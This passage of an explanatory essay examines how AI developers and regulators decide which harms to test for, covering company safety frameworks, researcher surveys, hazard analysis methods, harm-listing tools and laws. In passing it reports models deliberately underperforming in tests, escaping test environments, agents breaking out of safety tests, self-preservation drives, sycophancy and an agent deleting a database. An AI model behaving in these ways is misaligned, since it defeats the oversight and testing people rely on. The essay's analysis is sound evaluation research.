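| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that escapes human control | "Severe", with a lower "significant" level for some dangers |

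OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible way to cause harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the outcome must be severe. The outcome must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or infeasible to remedy.

The last criterion resembles the belief that harm is immediate, but a slow harm can still qualify if nothing can stop it. Emotional dependence would probably not qualify, because people can respond to it as it develops and because OpenAI sets a high bar for severity. The measurement criterion also keeps dangers without a good test off the main list. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, including a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests, in a second group for further research.

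A lack of methods also limits Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risk. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess.

### What falls outside them

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It still prohibited political manipulation and continued to study how its models affected users' emotional well-being.

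Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided AI safety experts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion, whose inclusion he considered one of the strengths of the first version. He worries a great deal about AI catastrophe, so that worry doesn't by itself lead to a list of risks as short as OpenAI's.

OpenAI now covers manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. But the company thinks monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a political influence campaign, which a tester may be unable to recognise from one account's requests. It is less convincing for a chatbot that manipulates its user, because testers can simulate that conversation.

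The same document has a much lower bar for severity, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Sixty deaths in one chemical attack would meet that bar, but sixty suicides after separate conversations would not. OpenAI could still count the suicides under its broader wording about severe harm.

Google comes closer to covering interaction harm. Its threshold for manipulation concerns a model that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over their interactions with it. However, Google classes this as misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model to cause harm. A chatbot that draws in a lonely user without anyone intending it seems to fall outside that category.

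Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. This makes sense for biological weapons, since a model that knows little biology can't help much with a pathogen. It makes less sense for sycophancy, because a much weaker model than GPT-4o could also have flattered users.

The companies also test for harms outside their frameworks, such as self-harm and child safety at Anthropic and emotional reliance at OpenAI. Anthropic writes that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns, and Google refers to its wider responsibility practices. But crossing a threshold in a framework can stop a release, and at OpenAI's highest level it can stop further development. Other harms can stop a release only if another process has the same authority, and OpenAI had no such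 process for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update.

The companies' choices also affect the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A developer indifferent to catastrophic risk may now have to test for it, and the law is less likely to require tests for harms that the early frameworks left out.

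### What AI researchers worry about

Most AI researchers don't specialise in catastrophic risk, and surveys find that they disagree about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of the 1,090 he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent, about ten people, worked on AI safety. Those ten were mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

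Field found that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate these risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think a danger deserves research and find the warnings about it exaggerated.

Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 1 means strongly disagree and 5 means strongly agree. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Field describes two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a tool that people can control and switch off, and another in which advanced AI is an agent that may develop its own drives and resist control.

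Many respondents didn't know the safety researchers' basic concepts. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 per cent knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) And 58 per cent knew little or nothing about scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people.

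Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

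Field also had respondents read either a short warning, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or another writer, or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed their views. If people were sceptical only because they hadn't heard the arguments, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect, though reading for under five minutes is a weak test.

The survey is less informative about what safety researchers overlook. They knew slightly less than others about some technical subjects, such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. But Field didn't ask how much anyone knew about discrimination, emotional dependence or the working conditions of people who label data. Asking about these might reveal an equally large gap in safety researchers' knowledge.

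The largest survey, by a team at University College London, had a different emphasis. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

The two surveys asked different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Field's 77 per cent. Field showed respondents a statement about catastrophe, whereas the London team asked an open question about worries. Someone who answers that question with "misinformation" may still think an AI catastrophe is possible. In another large survey that Field cites, about 40 per cent of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. Researchers may take catastrophe seriously even if they think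 of other dangers first, and a tester with a short deadline will probably start with the first danger they think of.

The London team also compared researchers with the British public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25 per cent of industry researchers thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, against 20 per cent of the public. Academic researchers were closer to the public, and even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from creators. Where researchers worked seems to have influenced their views as much as their expertise did.

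Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, so expecting very powerful AI doesn't always make people fearful.

The survey took place in summer 2024 (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025), two years before AI agents broke out of safety tests and into real companies' systems. Researchers' worries may have changed since then.

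### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

De Miguel Velazquez saw this dispute while teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation. Some practitioners were most concerned about artificial general intelligence and competition with China. Others replied that overreliance and bias were more immediate. Their claims often mirrored opposing media stories, which suggests that both groups had picked up some of their views second-hand.

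*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the concern with catastrophe to overlapping communities interested in existential risk, effective altruism (which tries to find the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations). It argues that these communities sustain their ideas through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

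People who get both their ideas about AI and their career advice from one community may seldom meet colleagues who rank harms differently. This could preserve a blind spot, as it can on a company's product team. But it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Climate scientists also share conferences, journals and funders, and the way to judge their claims is still to look at the evidence.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a more direct criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race to justify weaker safety standards for military AI than already apply to other dangerous systems. In an earlier paper with Meredith Whittaker, they argued that attention to hypothetical AI-assisted weapons had obscured how armed forces already use AI for surveillance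 and finding targets.

If they are right, the neglected harms include deaths in war as well as offensive replies and biased hiring. A framework that measures whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen may not measure how often an existing military system mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

It is harder to show that tests for catastrophe displace other tests. That would require knowing how a developer divided its staff and computing power before and after it expanded its work on weapons. At OpenAI, both kinds of testing have grown, since the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests while continuing to track biological weapons. This counts against a strict trade-off, but OpenAI might have added the emotional reliance test sooner if it had assigned fewer people to weapons testing.

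Some work helps with both kinds of risk. For example, simulating long conversations can reveal whether a user can gradually extract instructions for a weapon and whether a chatbot encourages a delusion. A tester would need to change only the simulated user and the scoring rule.

### Frequent harms and rare disasters

People who give priority to catastrophe reply that incident counts can't weigh rare disasters. Suppose a type of AI system causes 10,000 harms a year, each of size 1, for a total loss of 10,000. Suppose it also has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster of size 100 million. The expected loss from the disaster, which is its probability multiplied by its size, is:

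0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000

The disaster therefore has ten times the expected loss of the common harms. Yet there is a 99 per cent chance that none would occur in ten years, and an incident database would then contain 100,000 common harms and no disasters. A developer who set priorities from the database alone would neglect the larger risk. Developers can also learn from a common harm and correct their products, which may be impossible after a disaster on this scale.

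This is a good argument against relying only on incident counts, but the result depends on the 0.1 per cent chance. If the true chance is 0.01 per cent, the two expected losses are equal. If it is 0.001 per cent, the expected loss from the common harms is ten times larger. Ten years without a disaster would barely help decide between these figures, because such a period is at least 99 per cent likely under all three.

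Researchers often discuss p(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it and no historical data on such events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports expert guesses of 0 per cent (Yann LeCun), about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) and almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). These guesses concern the whole future of AI, so they can't go directly into a calculation for a single product in a single year.

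Breaking a disaster into steps makes the guesses easier to examine, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose a biological attack requires four things to go wrong. If each has a 20 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 0.16 per cent and the expected loss is 160,000. If each has a 10 per cent chance instead, the overall chance is 0.01 per cent and the expected loss is 10,000, the same as for the common harms. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much on every step.

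Tests can provide evidence about some of the steps. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful help at five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. If the model fails at every stage, an attack with its help is much less likely. But success provides little evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, or how many of them the police would stop. OpenAI's criteria for its main list require a plausible route to severe harm but set no minimum probability.

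A disaster may be possible even if nobody has measured its probability. But it shouldn't automatically get priority for testing, because one could then justify any test by imagining a large enough catastrophe. OpenAI asks for a plausible route to the harm, which at least excludes disasters that nobody can explain.

Even people who agree on the probability can disagree about what to test, because the choice also depends on how much a test would help. Suppose a month of testing for the common harms would prevent a fifth of them, which saves 2,000. If a month spent on the disaster would cut its probability by one hundredth, from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent, it would save 1,000, so the team should test for the common harms first, although the disaster has the larger expected loss. If that month would cut the probability by a tenth, it would save 10,000, and the team should start with the disaster.

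### Is "folk theory" a fair name?

Calling the published argument about catastrophic AI risk a "folk theory" is unfair, because parts of it, such as instrumental convergence, have their own literature and critics who dispute particular steps. A company that writes down its capability thresholds has something closer to a threat model than to a folk theory.

Still, a detailed argument can remain unchecked. Field quotes the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts two approaches to AI safety. Engineers start from problems in current systems, while people who take the philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible today. A thought experiment can show that a danger is possible, but usually not how likely it is.

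People can also accept the conclusion without knowing the argument for it. In Field's survey, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63 per cent knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the concept that safety researchers use to support that claim. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent accepted the claim while knowing little or nothing about the concept. Some of them may have known the reasoning under another name. For the rest, "folk theory" seems a fair label, as it does for many of the 35 per cent who thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI.

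Specialists who write out their arguments can still have unchecked assumptions. Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of advanced models and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model used software tools. Yet OpenAI had already warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to escape its test environment could undermine the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI had described the danger correctly but misjudged where it would first appear. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in evaluations or in training by trial and error.

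## What widens the range of risks that gets tested?

Several tools and methods help developers name more harms, but almost nobody has checked whether developers then test for those harms. OpenAI and Anthropic have widened their tests mostly after public failures. Laws can also force companies to assess risks, but they concentrate on a few extreme ones.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers use written procedures to find dangers that a team might otherwise overlook. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked AI practitioners whether two of these procedures could help with social harms.

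Take a hypothetical chatbot that a pharmacy offers to older customers. It reminds them to take their pills, answers questions about medicines and makes conversation. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the pharmacy's team would go through the chatbot's functions and ask how each could fail:

1. List the functions, which here are reminders, answers and conversation.
2. List the ways each function could go wrong, known as failure modes.
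3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is.
5. Identify the controls that might detect the failure and score how hard it is to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Decide what to do, starting with the highest numbers.

| Function | Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
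|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Sends none for a day | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
| Answers | Gives the wrong dose | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Conversation | Discourages a customer from seeing friends | 6 | 4 | 9 | 216 |

The table uses the standard detection scale, where 10 means hardest to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the reverse, which would make easily detected failures look riskier.

Isolation ranks first in this example mainly because it is hard to detect. An isolated customer who chats every evening looks like a satisfied one. FMEA can draw attention to a slow harm, but only if someone enters it in the table. A team that thinks of harm as a technical fault might leave the conversation row empty, because a charming chatbot that is always available is doing what its designers intended. The scores are also guesses. If the team rated the severity of isolation at 3 instead of 6, its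 number would fall to 108, the same as for a wrong dose.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't require anything to malfunction. The team looks at how people, companies and software influence one another:

1. **Define the losses.** The team lists the people the chatbot could affect, what they value and what they could lose. A customer could take an overdose or lose touch with friends. The team then names hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a customer who talks only to the chatbot for weeks.
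2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who controls what, and what information they get back. The company controls the chatbot through updates, and sees how many minutes customers spend chatting. The chatbot influences customers through its suggestions, and receives their replies.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each action, the team considers four possibilities: leaving it out, taking it in the wrong situation, taking it too early or too late, and stopping too soon or carrying on too long. Suggesting another chat is usually harmless, but it is unsafe when the customer has just said that a friend is at the door.
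4. **Write loss scenarios.** The team works out why an unsafe action might happen. Perhaps chatting time rises after an update, the company takes this as a sign of satisfaction, and the next update makes the chatbot even more inviting.

The team could test this scenario by having a simulated customer chat for 30 evenings and mention friends less and less, while testers check whether the chatbot ever encourages the customer to visit them. But a team whose folk theory of harm counts only injuries as losses in the first step would never write the scenario, even if it followed the rest of the procedure carefully.

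Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten. Participants liked the structure of both methods but thought FMEA paid little attention to the social setting, whereas STPA from the start included the people a system affects. They also doubted that either method would work well for a large language model, which has no single use to analyse.

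A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic. In an earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues cite, they concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

These were first impressions, and nobody carried out a full analysis or wrote a test. The participants already worked on social and ethical risks, so the study can't show whether FMEA or STPA would lead an engineer who had never thought about those risks to consider them. Neither method settles whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which these methods could make only marginally safer.

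### Tools that suggest harms

Other researchers have built software that suggests possible harms for developers to consider. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that fills in a grid. Each row is a group of people an AI system could affect, and each column is a way the system could go wrong, such as a false alarm. For each cell, the tool writes the start of a story, for example about a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. Crowdworkers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then complete the story by describing the harm.

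98 crowdworkers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples of possible harms from five systems, including ones for hiring and disease diagnosis. The researchers rejected only 7 per cent as nonsense or not harmful. For a system that checks employees' messages for toxic language, crowdworkers and GPT-3 each found about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they found 19. Part of that increase comes from having twice as many answers, but crowdworkers also wrote more about stereotypes, legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 wrote more about lost opportunities and well-being.

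Nine responsible AI specialists then looked at the results for some of these systems. All nine pointed out sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One said of the stress on content moderators, "I should have thought about them". But they also worried that reviewing hundreds of suggestions would be a lot of work, and that teams might copy the suggestions into a form without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend that teams brainstorm first and use the tool as a check.

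AHA! is also built on a narrow idea of harm. Its columns list only problematic behaviours, such as errors, so it isn't designed to find harm that a system causes when it works as intended, as the researchers acknowledge.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people writing prompts for a new AI application. As they write, the tool shows them news about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest who might use the application and who might get hurt. In preliminary interviews, none of the six Google employees without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

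In the main trial, 42 people listed possible harms of an email summariser, used one of three tools on another application, and then listed harms of an article summariser without help. On average, the 14 people who used Farsight named 2.4 more harms in the second list than in the first, and the 14 who used a simpler version named 3 more. The 14 who used a guide made from existing documents named slightly fewer.

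This is fairly strong evidence that Farsight taught people something, because they had to name the extra harms on their own. One participant went from thinking about "protecting the AI company" to thinking about users. But the trial took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. The researchers also told participants to name as many harms as they could, which is a different task from deciding which ones to test. The average ratings of the harms' likelihood and severity didn't clearly change, but the raters agreed so little that these ratings are hard to interpret.

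Later tools are more specialised. RiskRAG, described in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, draws its suggestions partly from other developers' model cards and recorded incidents. *Privy* (2025) concentrates on privacy. In its evaluation, which also involved 13 privacy experts, 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise used either a version with a language model or a plain template. The tool helped practitioners write good privacy assessments, and the language model improved them further. Good assessments may lead to better tests, but their quality alone doesn't show that they did.

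### Forms, and the people who ignore them

An impact assessment is a document in which developers describe a project, the people it could affect, the harm it might do and their plans to prevent it. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) designed a template for one with the help of 25 industry researchers and 16 specialists. Users of the template have to consider intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse separately, which directly challenges the belief that harm needs an attacker.

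Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template for a week and spent an average of 81 minutes on it. One had assumed that a project could do no harm because it was "merely assistive tech for blind people". The intern then found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. This plan is a more concrete result than a longer list of harms, but it concerned the product, not its tests, and the researchers did not follow up on it.

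All 15 interns said they would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again themselves. Many found it too long. One said they would fill it in if the team were going to discuss it in a meeting, but probably not voluntarily for other projects. The interns rated it less useful for preventing harms (3.67 out of 5) than for identifying them (4.07). Permanent staff might be even less willing to spend the time, since they may have more competing duties.

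People who volunteer for such studies may already care about the subject. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks at people who don't. The researchers observed meetings at an organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training. Responsible AI (RAI) came up once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. Another team filled in its templates to show clients that it had complied, but did so after the work was done, which was probably too late to influence the design of any tests.

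The researchers then used a language model to write stories about surprising harms that a practitioner's own product might cause. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to an accessible lift because it gets little use, and the lift eventually traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

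This suggests that some engineers who seem to have narrow beliefs about harm just haven't seen a reason to think about it. But Nahar and colleagues deliberately made the stories severe and surprising, and a vivid story can make a rare harm seem common. An engineer might replace one folk theory with another and start testing whether users could get trapped in a lift without checking how often anything similar happens.

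### Tests based on incidents

Most of these tools do not produce tests, but recorded incidents can be turned into test cases. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) began with five guides on AI and children, published by the American Psychological Association and two child safety organisations, and used them to define six categories of harm. These were education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. Kong then searched two incident databases and found 90 relevant incidents. Most fitted the existing categories, so the incidents added few new kinds of harm, but they supplied realistic situations.

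Kong had a language model write five unsafe prompts for each of 13 incidents involving education. Three versions of Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags unsafe messages, detected only 48 to 51 per cent of them. All three missed a request for the answers to a set of science questions before an exam.

The test covers a harm that most safety tests leave out, but it still treats harm as a forbidden request. Kong instructed the language model to write prompts with "harmful intention" and to avoid benign ones such as "solve this problem". As a result, 37 of the 65 unsafe prompts were about cheating. A pupil who politely asks for help with every exercise and gradually stops thinking would send the kind of prompt that Kong excluded. Testing for that harm would require following the pupil over many exercises.

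Kumar and colleagues use incidents to find what an existing test leaves out. Their Agent Incident Registry contains 487 records of public disclosures about AI agents, sorted by attributes including the type of system and what triggered the event. They sorted the test cases in InjecAgent the same way and found that the cases covered only three of the registry's 12 types of system.

InjecAgent also leaves out failures without an attacker, although 87 of the 92 such failures in the registry had real consequences for someone. To test for them, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system it works on, without adding hostile instructions. For example, a tester might give a coding agent a routine task and permission to delete a database, then see whether it deletes the database.

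The researchers say they already use the registry to create scenarios for their own red teaming. They don't report whether those scenarios reveal more problems. They disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents. They also warn that the number of records of each kind shouldn't determine what to test first, because the registry contains only what somebody chose to publish.

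The main objection to all such methods is that they prepare developers for failures that have already happened. Anthropic can now test how a model behaves in an exercise with no permitted solution, but the next serious incident may have nothing to do with exercises. The objection is strong against tests that closely copy an incident, but weaker when testers look for the mechanism behind it. For example, a hospital that plans to automate nurse scheduling could learn from the trouble Starbucks had with its scheduling software.

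In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) try to make such connections automatically. Their software compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents and picks out the most relevant, which can come from a different industry. A language model rated its choices above those of a simpler method in 86 per cent of comparisons. However, the researchers had also trained the software on a language model's relevance ratings, so this result mostly shows that the software's choices match language models' ratings of relevance.

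Tang and colleagues also tried the software on products from the following 20 months, and it did almost as well. But they again measured how relevant the old incidents seemed, and didn't check what went wrong with those products. A better answer to the objection would be to select tests using only incidents from before a certain date, then count how many later incidents those tests would have caught, though even that wouldn't help with a disaster that has no precedent.

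### Outside testers and affected people

One research scientist described the problem to Rismani and colleagues by asking, "Who is it in a room?" Another participant worried about "imposing an American lens" on products used around the world. Many participants wanted to involve the communities a product might affect, but said finding people, explaining the project and running the discussion took time that product teams didn't want to give.

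In the AHA! experiment, crowdworkers' and GPT-3's answers emphasized different harms, which is some evidence that a wider group would name different ones. But crowdworkers may not be the people a system affects. Of those who answered whether an AI system had ever harmed them, only about 15 per cent believed one had. A rejected loan applicant might describe consequences that neither a crowdworker nor a language model would predict.

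Outsiders can also run tests without the developer's permission. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used prompts about eating disorders that included slang a security specialist might not know, and it published the results without needing the companies' approval. But outside testers usually can't see how real users' conversations develop over months, and they can't make a company delay a release.

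Bringing in outsiders doesn't guarantee a wider range of tests either, because a company may choose people who think about harm the same way its own testers do. To widen the range, it would need to involve people such as teachers, carers or baristas before settling on a test plan. If they only see a finished list of prompts, they can correct the wording but will have little chance to add a missing harm.

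### What the law makes developers assess

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

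California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require such an open-ended search. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI system helping with one of the same types of weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most severe risks from large developers' models.

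A legal duty can change tests more directly than a template, because a product manager can't ignore it. But companies may assign their best testers to the risks the law names and treat everything else as optional, much as some Chinese red teams tested only the keywords they were given. They could easily leave out emotional dependence, for example, because it harms people one at a time and so falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

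That limit in the law comes partly from the companies' own frameworks, which already concentrated on extreme risks. A legal minimum narrows testing only if it takes people or money away from other tests, and there are no good measurements of whether it does. A law could also widen the range of risks engineers think about, as data protection law did for privacy in Europe. For example, a law that named emotional dependence might teach engineers to look for it.

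The European code's wider search partly answers the objection, but it will be hard to enforce. A regulator can fairly easily check whether a company assessed the risk of cyberattacks, but will find it much harder to prove that the company should have thought of a harm nobody had named. The search also depends on the imagination of whoever carries it out, which is the problem that hazard analysis and harm-listing tools are meant to solve.

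### Do these remedies change what gets tested?

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined how researchers had evaluated 27 tools, including checklists, workshop guides and software. Most evaluations in the 37 publications it covered dealt with usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the intended change. Two of these four relied on a classroom case study and a series of pilot workshops.

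A tool's usability can conflict with its effectiveness. Designers often try to fit a tool to the way a team already works, but the team needs the tool because that way of working misses harms. Many evaluations also studied one person using a tool alone. At work, that person might find a harm quickly but fail to persuade a manager to pay for a test.

Berman and colleagues searched for tools in late 2022 and selected them for variety, so their counts don't show how common good evaluations are today. They also examined only public documents, so they may have missed effects that companies measured privately. More recent studies have gone beyond usability. Wang and colleagues counted the harms people could name without help, and Nahar and colleagues measured how long practitioners spent looking for harms. But these studies measured what a tool can do in a trial, and did not follow participants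 back to work to see which tests they ran.

Researchers could measure that with a method called difference-in-differences, which Berman and colleagues mention as an option when a randomised trial isn't possible. Suppose two groups of product teams each test for six kinds of harm, and only one group receives a new tool. Six months later, the teams with the tool test for ten kinds of harm and the others test for eight. The estimated effect of the tool is:

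(10 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 2

The first group tested for four more kinds of harm than before, but the second group's results suggest that it would have added two of those without the tool, perhaps because of a new law or a widely reported incident. This estimate holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is doubtful if the keenest teams volunteered to use it. Researchers would also have to read the new tests, because a team could add two kinds of harm to its count by writing one prompt for each.
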